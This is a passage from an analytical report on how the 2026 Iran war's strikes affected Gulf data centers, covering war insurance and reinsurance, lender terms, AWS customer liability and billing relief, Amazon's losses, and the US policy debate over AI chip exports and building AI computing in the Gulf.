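Every policy also has a limit, the most it will pay. Some allow the insurer to cancel after giving notice, often 30 days, so an owner can lose cover partway through a war. If an owner declares a value of $8 billion for a campus that would cost $10 billion to rebuild, many policies would pay only 80% of any claim, even a small one. *Middle East conflict*, from Marsh, another large broker, warns that rising prices can leave owners underinsured in this way.

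### Gulf prices and capacity in 2026

On 2 April, *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026) quoted the clearest figures for data centers, from Joe Peiser, an executive at the broker Aon. Before the war, a policy paying up to $100 million for war and terrorism damage cost $250,000 a year, or 0.25% of the limit. By 2 April it cost $5 million, or 5%. These figures come from one broker, a week before the ceasefire. Prices may have fallen afterwards and risen again in July, but no comparable later figures are known.

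Owners who were already insured kept their old premiums. Peiser estimated that insurers had $50 billion of such cover in force in the Middle East, at premiums far below what the danger now justified. At 0.25% of the insured value a year, those policies would have brought in about $125 million annually. Lockton puts losses from the conflict since February at about $2.1 billion, equal to nearly 17 years of those premiums, although some of the losses may fall outside these policies. It expects the total to rise as companies finish counting their lost income. Peiser put insurers' losses from four years of war in Ukraine, where they had sold much less cover, at $750 million.

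Insurers had expected the first large claims to come from energy companies. S&P Global reported in March that damage on land would lead to claims under political violence and "war-on-land" policies. It also reported that the ratings agency Moody's expected one of the first claims to come from the refineries of Bapco, Bahrain's state energy company. Lawyers writing in Hart Energy (2026) on 18 March said a legal battle over who would pay for damaged Gulf energy sites had already begun.

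The better-known price rises in the Gulf were for ships, whose war cover works differently. An insurer can usually cancel a tanker's cover at a few days' notice and quote a new price for the next voyage. The owner can also move the tanker, which, as Peiser noted, is "not an option with data centers". Ship rates can't be compared directly with data center rates either, because they normally cover about a week in the danger zone rather than a full year. At 1% a week, insuring a ship for a year would cost 52% of its value.

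### How reinsurance limits cover for one site

No single insurer would normally cover a site worth billions. Thirty insurers might each take $100 million to make up $3 billion, and each would pass part of its share to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. If the reinsurers exclude war damage in the Gulf when they renew their contracts, each insurer has to carry its whole share, and many will reduce it or withdraw. The total cover available can therefore fall sharply even if no insurer has run out of money.

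Insurers also find it harder to spread the risk of war than the risk of fire. An insurer with policies on 100 buildings in 100 cities can expect only a few fires a year, but one war can damage many of its buildings in the Gulf in a single week. Research by the broker Howden found that war risks and other exposures cluster across data centers in ways that individual insurance programs don't account for (Rosanes, 2026, *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped*). For example, the same reinsurer might cover the policies of a data center, the power station that supplies it and a bank that depends on it, so one attack could lead to claims on all three.

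Very large data centers were hard to insure even without a war. In June, the ratings agency AM Best warned that they would need more cover than the property insurance market had ever handled (Frank (2026), in *Data centers’ insurance needs ‘may be difficult to meet,’ report says*). An analyst at S&P Global Ratings called them a growth opportunity for insurers (Delpuech (2026), in *Boom in Hyperscale Data Centers Puts Re/Insurers to the Test*). These views can both be right, because insurers want the premiums but cannot risk too much on one site. By September, developers faced skeptical insurers on top of hardware shortages and permitting delays (McDonnell (2026), in *Data centers have an insurance problem*). These reports concern data centers in general, so they do not measure the effect of the Iran war.

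### The premium on a $10 billion campus

If a developer insures a $10 billion campus for its full value, and the price of war cover rises from 0.05% to 1% of that value per year, the annual premium rises from $5 million to $100 million. If investors and lenders expect an average return of 8%, the campus's capital costs $800 million a year. The table also shows the premium at Peiser's two rates.

| Annual rate | Premium | Compared with the $800 million cost of capital |
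|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (assumed, before) | $5 million | 0.6% |
| 1% (assumed, after) | $100 million | 12.5% |
| 0.25% (Peiser, before) | $25 million | 3% |
| 5% (Peiser, after) | $500 million | 62.5% |

Peiser's rates probably exaggerate the cost of insuring a whole campus. A $100 million policy on a large site can pay out in full after one moderately bad fire, while a policy for the full $10 billion would do so only if the whole campus were destroyed. Insurers therefore charge more per dollar of coverage for the first $100 million than for the rest.

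Raising the premium from 0.05% to 1% adds $95 million a year to the cost of a $10 billion campus, as much as an increase in the cost of capital from 8% to almost 9%. Stargate UAE has a budget of $30 billion for one gigawatt, so $10 billion would buy about a third of a gigawatt. A campus of that size running at full power would use about 2.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year. To offset the extra premium, its electricity would have to be about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper than at a safer site. A developer with other strong reasons to choose the Gulf might accept that. At Peiser's rates, the extra cost is $475 million, or 16 cents per kilowatt-hour. Large industrial users in the United States typically pay less than that for power, so a Gulf campus would be more expensive even with free electricity.

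In April, however, the developer could not have bought this much cover at any of these prices. The most it could buy was $100 million, which would insure 1% of the campus for about $5 million a year and leave the developer to bear the other $9.9 billion of risk. The choice of site then depends less on the premium than on whether the owner could survive the loss. Amazon had $143 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, but a developer whose only large asset is the campus could go bankrupt.

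### What lenders require

Banks that finance a single large project expect repayment from its income, so they want to be sure it will be rebuilt if it is destroyed. They usually require the borrower to insure the site and its income, and to have claims paid to the lenders first. In a dangerous region, they may also require political violence cover. Many loan agreements relax these conditions if the cover is no longer available on reasonable terms. Lenders may then ask for more money from the owners, a cash reserve, or a guarantee from a parent company or government.

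If banks lent $7 billion toward the $10 billion campus, the pre-war maximum cover of $3 billion would protect 43% of the loan, while April's maximum of $100 million would protect 1.4%.

A higher premium also reduces how much a developer can borrow. Suppose the campus earns $1 billion a year after running costs and owes the banks $750 million a year, and the banks require income of at least 1.25 times the payments. An extra premium of $95 million would cut income to $905 million and lower the ratio from 1.33 to 1.21, below the banks' minimum. To meet the requirement, the developer would have to borrow about $240 million less and find that money elsewhere.

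Marsh says political risk insurance can help a project get better financing terms. That is plausible, but Marsh earns money by arranging such policies. It is unclear whether banks repriced or delayed any particular Gulf data-center loan in 2026, or whether a Gulf government guaranteed one. Loan terms are usually confidential, and state-owned investors can support a project by investing more of their own money instead of issuing a guarantee.

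### What AWS owed its customers

The versions of AWS's standard customer agreement published before the war gave customers little claim to compensation. They excused AWS from liability for failures resulting from causes beyond its reasonable control, and listed war among those causes. They also made customers responsible for backing up their own data, ruled out compensation for lost profits and lost data, and limited any other liability to what the customer had paid for the affected service over the previous 12 months. Governments and large banks often negotiate their own contracts, which may be more generous.

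A company might pay AWS $200,000 a year for storage and need $5 million to recreate its lost records. If the war clause applies, AWS owes the company nothing. Even if a court found that the clause did not apply and also set aside the exclusion for lost data, the contract's liability limit would still cap the claim at $200,000.

A customer could argue that AWS's conduct, rather than the drones, caused some of its loss. Hours after the first strike, AWS was still recommending the UAE's other zones, one of which failed the next morning. A customer that rebuilt there on AWS's advice, and could show that it would otherwise have left the country, would have the best case. AWS could answer that it had also suggested other regions and that everyone knew about the war.

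It is unclear whether any customer has sued. Abuwasel (2026) wrote on 12 March in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* that the legal consequences were only beginning to appear. Customers who discovered in September that their data was gone had a new reason to claim, but companies often settle such disputes privately.

### Billing relief

AWS normally credits customers when a service falls below its promised availability, but its service agreements exclude outages caused by events beyond its control. It still waived all "usage-related charges" in the UAE region for March, a spokesperson told CSO, a security magazine. By the time of its 30 April notice, it had suspended billing in both damaged regions. Slashdot's *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers*, quoting Ars Technica, gives an estimated cost of $150 million for the March waiver.

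The term "usage-related" may not cover customers that had committed to pay for servers for one or three years in return for a discount, because they owe the money whether or not they use the servers. AWS has not publicly said how it treated them.

AWS also removed the March usage data from customers' billing reports, though it told CSO that it had not deleted the data and would provide it on request. The data lists the servers and disks customers were renting, which would help them rebuild their systems or prove a loss to an insurer.

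AWS's waiver covered only the price of the service, which may be a small part of what a customer lost. For example, a shop that paid AWS $1,000 a month and lost $50,000 in sales would save $1,000 from a one-month waiver.

### Customers' own insurance

A Dubai bank whose app failed in March probably could not recover its losses from its ordinary property insurer, because the standard policy covers damage to the bank's own buildings and they were undamaged. Contingent business-interruption insurance covers losses from damage at a supplier, but the bank would have needed a policy that included cloud providers and did not exclude war. Cyber insurance often covers cloud outages caused by hackers or software faults, but it commonly excludes war and physical damage.

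Lockton notes that insurers did not consider contingent losses a major risk until Russia's invasion of Ukraine led to some of the most severe claims. The problem also exists in peacetime. Wood (2026), in *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy*, reported in November that three financial regulators had each given a different answer on data-center outages, and that none had settled who pays.

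### What the damage cost Amazon

Amazon has not published a separate figure for the damage. Its first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026) includes the damage in "other operating expense", which came to $447 million. That item also covers write-downs of other assets and the gradual write-off of intangible assets, such as those from acquisitions. It was $308 million a year earlier, when there was no war damage, so the damage charge was probably well under $447 million. The $139 million increase isn't a reliable estimate of the charge because the other costs change too.

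Even the full $447 million was less than 2% of Amazon's operating income for the quarter, and slightly less than the company spent on property and equipment on an average day. But accounting charges for destroyed equipment are normally based on its remaining value on the company's books. Replacing the buildings and servers may cost much more, and Amazon would record that spending as investment. The quarter also ended on 31 March, before the strikes of April and July and before AWS gave up on recovering data in Bahrain and mec1-az2.

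It is unclear what Amazon recorded for those later losses, but its profits still grew. AWS's operating income rose to $16.6 billion in the second quarter, from $10.2 billion a year earlier, according to Amazon (2026). In the third quarter, the whole company earned $28.1 billion at what Amazon (2026) called its highest operating margin ever.

The waived bills are a separate cost because they reduce revenue rather than add to expenses. The $150 million estimate for March equals 0.4% of AWS's revenue for the quarter. If billing had stayed suspended through November at the same monthly cost, the total would be $1.35 billion. The actual total is probably much lower because most customers moved to other regions, where many presumably pay AWS.

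Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers* counts only the cost of customer credits as Amazon's loss from the strikes, leaving out damage to the buildings. It also says insurance won't cover the loss, but it bases this on an insurance specialist's general remark that policies typically exclude war, not on Amazon's own policies. In its filing, Amazon warns only that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for losses from events that include armed hostilities. The company has not publicly said whether it had war cover in the Gulf or made a claim.

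### Compensation from Iran

If the strikes were unlawful, Iran owes compensation under international law, and an insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the owner's right to seek it. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council set up a commission that paid $52.4 billion to governments, companies and individuals from a share of Iraq's oil revenue. It made its last payment in 2022. A similar body for Iran would need either Iran's agreement or a Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

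## The debate over placing American AI computing in the Gulf

In April 2026 a developer could insure only a small part of a large Gulf data center against war, but the companies behind the region's biggest AI projects kept building. By early December, no American company was known to have pulled out of those projects. On 10 July, two days after the ceasefire collapsed, the United States made it easier to send AI chips to the UAE. Because of the war, the UAE will probably spread the largest project over several sites. The war also added a new argument to an older dispute about how much American AI computing should be in the Gulf.

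### Agreements and construction before the war

On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments unveiled a five-gigawatt UAE-US AI campus. Under the terms described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 builds the campus, several American companies help run it, and only American hyperscale providers and other approved cloud companies may use the computing. Both governments also promised to tighten checks on customers. The Straits Times reported that, in exchange for Nvidia's chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate data centers in the United States.

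Stargate UAE is the campus's first gigawatt. Khazna, a data-center company owned by G42, is building it in five phases, and in October 2025 G42 expected to finish all of them in three years (The National, *Stargate UAE progress*, 2025). OpenAI and Oracle will operate the site, which will use Nvidia GB300 chips and Cisco networking equipment, according to Converge Digest. By December 2025, builders had poured more than 100,000 cubic meters of concrete for the first 200 megawatts (Kamel, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025).

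| Project | Planned size | Builder | Main users | Stage on 28 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI campus | 5 GW | G42 | American cloud and AI companies | First gigawatt under construction |
| Stargate UAE (part of the campus) | 1 GW, $30 billion | Khazna | OpenAI | First 200 MW due in four to seven months |
| Humain's site for xAI, Saudi Arabia | About 500 MW | Humain | xAI | Announced; progress unclear |

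Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, had larger plans than the xAI site. It said its projects would use about 600,000 Nvidia chips, and AMD agreed to supply chips that would draw up to a gigawatt of power by 2030, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*. Amazon had committed $5 billion to an AI hub in Saudi Arabia. Microsoft had announced in November 2025 that its spending in the UAE would reach $15.2 billion by the end of 2029.

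None of these sites could operate without American export licenses. On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, on strict security and reporting conditions (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). G42 (2025) described this as moving "from planning to deployment". Each chip needs roughly 2 to 2.5 kilowatts, including cooling, so 35,000 would use 70 to 90 megawatts, less than half of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts. The full gigawatt would need 400,000 to 500,000 chips. The UAE had a preliminary agreement to import hundreds of thousands, but just before the war it still needed U.S. approval for most of them.

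### Chips, model weights and saved copies

A strike on an AI campus would cause different losses from Iran's strikes on AWS. AWS customers lost records, some of which existed nowhere else. The most valuable data on an AI campus is the model weights, the files that hold a trained model, and a company can easily keep copies of those on other continents. The chips are much harder to replace. Fourteen racks, the number reportedly lost at one AWS site in March, would hold about 1,000 GB300 chips on an AI campus and cost roughly $50 million. Replacements may take months to arrive because demand exceeds supply.

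Model training can stop and resume because the software regularly saves its progress. For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each saved copy is about 14 terabytes. Sending it abroad takes about 20 minutes over a 100-gigabit connection, or three hours if cable damage cuts the speed to 10 gigabits. A company that saves every hour and sends each copy to Europe would normally lose less than two hours of work in a strike.

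A company that keeps copies of its work abroad would still lose the machines in a strike. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 chips for 90 days, and a strike destroys the site on day 60. The copies preserve the first 60 days' work, but the last 30 days need another 100,000 chips, which somebody else is probably using. The company can take them from another project or finish late. In a close race between AI developers, a delay of several months could hurt the company more than losing the building.

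A company can shift the work of answering users' requests to another site within minutes if that site has the model's weights and free chips. Few companies leave expensive chips idle for this purpose, but one that also trains models can pause a training run in Texas and use those chips to answer users in Dubai.

The users' own data is harder to move. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said Stargate UAE, once finished, could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. If ministries and hospitals use it to process records that must stay in the country, they will have the same problem as AWS's customers in March, even if a copy of the model is still working in Texas.

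### The case for building in the Gulf

Supporters see the projects as a way to tie the Gulf to American technology and bring its money to the United States. The Commerce Department said the November licenses would promote "continued American AI dominance". Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, pointed to Emirati investment in American data centers, energy systems and chip factories. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, called the approach "Compute Diplomacy".

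The Gulf also offers cheap energy, abundant funding and a good location. The Commerce Department noted that nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the UAE. A week after the March strikes, Kahn considered these advantages intact.

The energy argument is weaker at the scale of the whole campus. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Five gigawatts running all year comes to about 44 terawatt-hours. The country would have to build a lot of generating capacity to supply that, and energy facilities were Iran's most frequent non-military target in the Gulf monarchies. The UAE can reply that American developers often wait years for a grid connection, while its own government can decide quickly to build a power station. However, war insurance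 could offset much of the saving from cheap electricity.

Supporters also argue that if the Gulf states can't buy AI technology from the United States, they will buy it from China. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, said in 2025 that refusing them American chips would push them toward the Chinese company Huawei. It was not clear that Huawei could have supplied them. In June 2025, an American export-control official told Congress that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for China. That is at most half the number Stargate UAE needs, and Huawei's chips were less powerful than American ones. The argument will get stronger if Chinese production grows, since the campus is meant to operate for decades.

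### Building with air defenses

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council, told the Guardian in March that committing further to the Middle East might mean putting missile defense on data centers, but he did not endorse the projects. Daniel Benaim, the former diplomat who called hardening "vitally necessary", came closer to recommending that the Gulf build and protect them.

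This approach keeps the economic and diplomatic benefits and addresses the main lesson of March, that nobody had planned for drones. Its weakness is that air defense doesn't stop every drone. At the UAE's national interception rate, at least one drone in an attack of 20 would probably hit its target, and a hit on the chillers alone could shut down the site.

But an AI campus may tolerate such damage better than a bank's data center, because a bank cannot pause its payments for three months. If reinforced walls protect the chips and a copy of the training run is safe abroad, the AI operator can replace the chillers and continue, having lost time but kept its most expensive equipment.

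An American commitment to defend the Stargate UAE campus would be harder to obtain than concrete fortification. The United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a status that eases military cooperation but does not oblige American forces to protect Emirati territory or private buildings there. The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base and could benefit from the base's defenses, but Iran attacked the base during the war.

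### Limiting the Gulf to serving nearby users

Another option is to let Gulf sites serve users in the region but train the most advanced models elsewhere. A strike would then interrupt a service that could be moved to other sites, without delaying the next model. No prominent analyst is known to have proposed such a formal limit after the strikes. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a similar rule, but it limited the share of computing in a country rather than the kind of work done there. Large American cloud companies could not have put more than 7% of their AI computing in any one country outside a group of close allies, which did not include the UAE. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before it took effect.

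The projects' publicity is similar to this position. The Commerce Department described the campus as a regional platform for fast service to nearby users, and Converge Digest lists quick responses and scientific research among Stargate UAE's purposes. But the announced terms only restrict who may use the chips and do not limit whether those users train models on them.

Serving users from nearby data centers saves only tens of milliseconds. A round trip through fiber takes about 32 milliseconds over a distance of 3,200 km, and perhaps 50 between Dubai and Frankfurt. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's full answer will not notice the difference, though it matters more in a spoken conversation. Data residency is a stronger reason than speed to serve users locally.

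A limit would also be hard to enforce, because the same chips can train models and serve users. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from those that score well. From outside, much of that activity looks like serving users. To tell the two apart, inspectors would need access to the operator's records, which American companies might grant to the US government but not to the Emirati government.

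G42 would probably object to a narrow definition of "nearby", because its chief executive, Peng Xiao, described AI services in October as a possible export business for the UAE, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

### Keeping frontier training in the United States or allied countries

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument against training in the Gulf in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wanted the largest AI data centers built in the United States or close democratic allies. He warned that a Gulf government hosting them could steal the models' weights, or seize the data centers once it understood how powerful the models were. The 2026 war added the danger that a host's neighbor could destroy the site.

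*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares foreign computing to borrowed aircraft carriers and airfields, which a country can lose when it needs them most. It proposes measuring a nation's AI sovereignty as the share of its computing that it controls, so a country with 90 units at home and 10 abroad would score 90%. Stargate UAE is difficult to score because an Emirati company owns the building, American companies operate it, and the US government controls the supply of chips. Either government could disrupt it, but neither could easily run it alone. The paper's model also treats an attack on data centers, such as Iran's, as one way to reduce a rival's national power. The model is qualitative, so it cannot show how much the loss of one campus would matter.

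The main objection to training AI only in the United States is that it gives up Gulf money and slows expansion if American power plants and grids cannot keep up. American data centers could also be attacked, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the Financial Times that physical attacks would not be limited to the Middle East. But Iran's drones cannot reach New Mexico from Iran, so attacking a data center in New Mexico would require saboteurs or a far more capable military.

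American sites also appear large enough for OpenAI to train without the Gulf. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that one site will have computing power equal to 5.1 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip, by the end of 2028. If one GB300 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, Stargate UAE would equal 1 to 1.25 million H100s, less than a quarter as much. OpenAI would feel the loss of the Abu Dhabi site but could keep training new models. This weakens the claim that American AI needs the Gulf's computing, though not the diplomatic and financial reasons for building there.

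### Chip diversion, theft of weights and physical attack

Before the war, critics in Washington worried mainly about China. Chips sent to the Gulf could reach Chinese buyers, or a Gulf company could rent them to Chinese customers over the internet. Someone could also steal a trained model's weights. The weights of a trillion-parameter model may fit into two terabytes, which a pocket-sized drive can hold.

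| Danger | What the United States loses | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Chip diversion | Its lead over China in computing | Inspections and checks on customers |
| Theft of weights | Exclusive use of a model | Encryption and limits on staff access |
| Physical attack | Chips, and months of work on them | Air defenses, and spare capacity elsewhere |

Protecting AI computing from attack can increase other risks. Storing copies of a model's weights in five countries protects the model from missile strikes but gives thieves more places to steal it from. Spreading chips over many sites makes them harder to destroy, but also harder to inspect.

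An attack can also make theft easier. In March, Amazon evacuated its staff from a damaged site, and firefighters and officials decided who could enter. If this happened at an AI campus, strangers might have access to machines that hold unencrypted model weights in memory, at least until the power failed. After a bad fire, inspectors would have to determine whether missing chips had burned or been stolen. Neither kind of theft is known to have happened in the Gulf, but security plans written for peacetime may not cover them.

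### The export rule of 10 July

The war made the Trump administration less strict about diversion to China, at least in the UAE. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), these recipients no longer need licenses for AI chips in the country:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces;
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

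The Commerce Department gave the UAE's help in the war as one reason. It wrote that the country "played a key role advancing U.S. interests" during the offensive against Iran, but did not describe that role. This wording is hard to reconcile with the Gulf states' insistence that they had not let the United States attack from their territory, and Iran could use the department's statement to justify further strikes.

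The department kept some controls. Other companies in the UAE still need licenses, and the approved ones must still obey separate bans on particular users and uses. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department acts. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it. The department also has export control staff in the UAE to watch for smuggling.

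Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE had joined a group of NATO members and other allies, and was its only member outside the international export-control agreements. Saudi Arabia was not in the group, so Humain still needed licenses. Licenses for G42 had been contentious, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new system does not allow for that debate inside the administration.

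Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, objected at once. She cited reports of diversion to China and said that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the new status would strengthen AI security. He has an obvious interest in the rule, but the rule does give both companies a reason to satisfy American inspectors before April.

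Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes growing support in both parties in Congress for tighter controls on chip exports. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that people had smuggled computers with Nvidia chips into China, and Warren said she would start the process of a criminal referral (Combs, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells US Senate 'computers were smuggled' to China*). His testimony does not establish that any of the computers went through G42 or Humain. Congress was still considering stricter controls in early December, and a new law could override the July rule.

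Even after the strikes, Congress still focused mainly on the older worry about China. The danger of physical attack had more influence on engineers, insurers and Emirati planners, who had to decide what to build and where.

### What governments and companies decided after March

State-backed companies kept building the Abu Dhabi campus during the war and took measures to protect workers at the height of the fighting, people familiar with the matter told the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah in September. Later that month, Reuters reported the plan to disperse most of the campus and add air defenses. Stargate UAE, the campus's first gigawatt, was to go ahead largely as planned.

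Training AI models is harder to split between distant sites than serving users. If the UAE spreads the remaining four gigawatts across the country, it may end up with a network better suited to serving users than to training, even though no government has required this.

Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts seem to be running late. In December 2025, the builders expected to finish them by the end of September 2026. On 26 October, EconoTimes still described them as expected in 2026, and there was no known announcement of their opening by early December. Nobody has publicly blamed the war, and large data centers often open late for ordinary reasons.

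The companies' responses differed more in tone than in substance:

| Company | Known position after the strikes |
|---|---|
| G42 | Said in September that work was progressing as planned |
| OpenAI | Reported "good progress" in September; signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi by November |
| Oracle | Did not answer Reuters about the campus; was opening more data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia by late October |
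| Nvidia | Did not answer Reuters about the campus |
| Microsoft | No announced change to its UAE spending plan |
| Humain | Said its plan for more than six gigawatts was on schedule |

Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that OpenAI's agreements cover energy, investment and public services. Gulf funds were reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI has a reason to sound confident about the region if it hopes to raise money there, so its statements are weaker evidence of progress than an opening date would be.

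### Whether investment fell

Nobody has published a reliable total for data-center investment in the Gulf in 2026, so it is unclear whether spending fell after the strikes. The $2 trillion that governments and companies pledged during Trump's 2025 tour is not evidence either way, because the pledges predate the war and cover far more than AI.

The UAE still planned to build five gigawatts of capacity and Humain more than six, so investment did not fall by that measure. But a company can spend less for years without changing its target, and dispersing data centers may raise the cost of each gigawatt.

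Private investors' willingness to lend to Humain or buy its shares would be a better measure of the perceived danger than the state-owned company's targets. Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors in September, according to Al-Eqtisadiah, but the result is not publicly known. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, $2.5 billion would pay for about 83 megawatts, or just over 1% of Humain's plan. Humain could borrow more, and the Saudi state could pay for much of the rest.

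The Gulf's share of AI computing could also shrink even if no projects there are canceled, because AI companies are expanding so quickly elsewhere. In August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's energy company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That lease is for twice the capacity of the entire Abu Dhabi campus.
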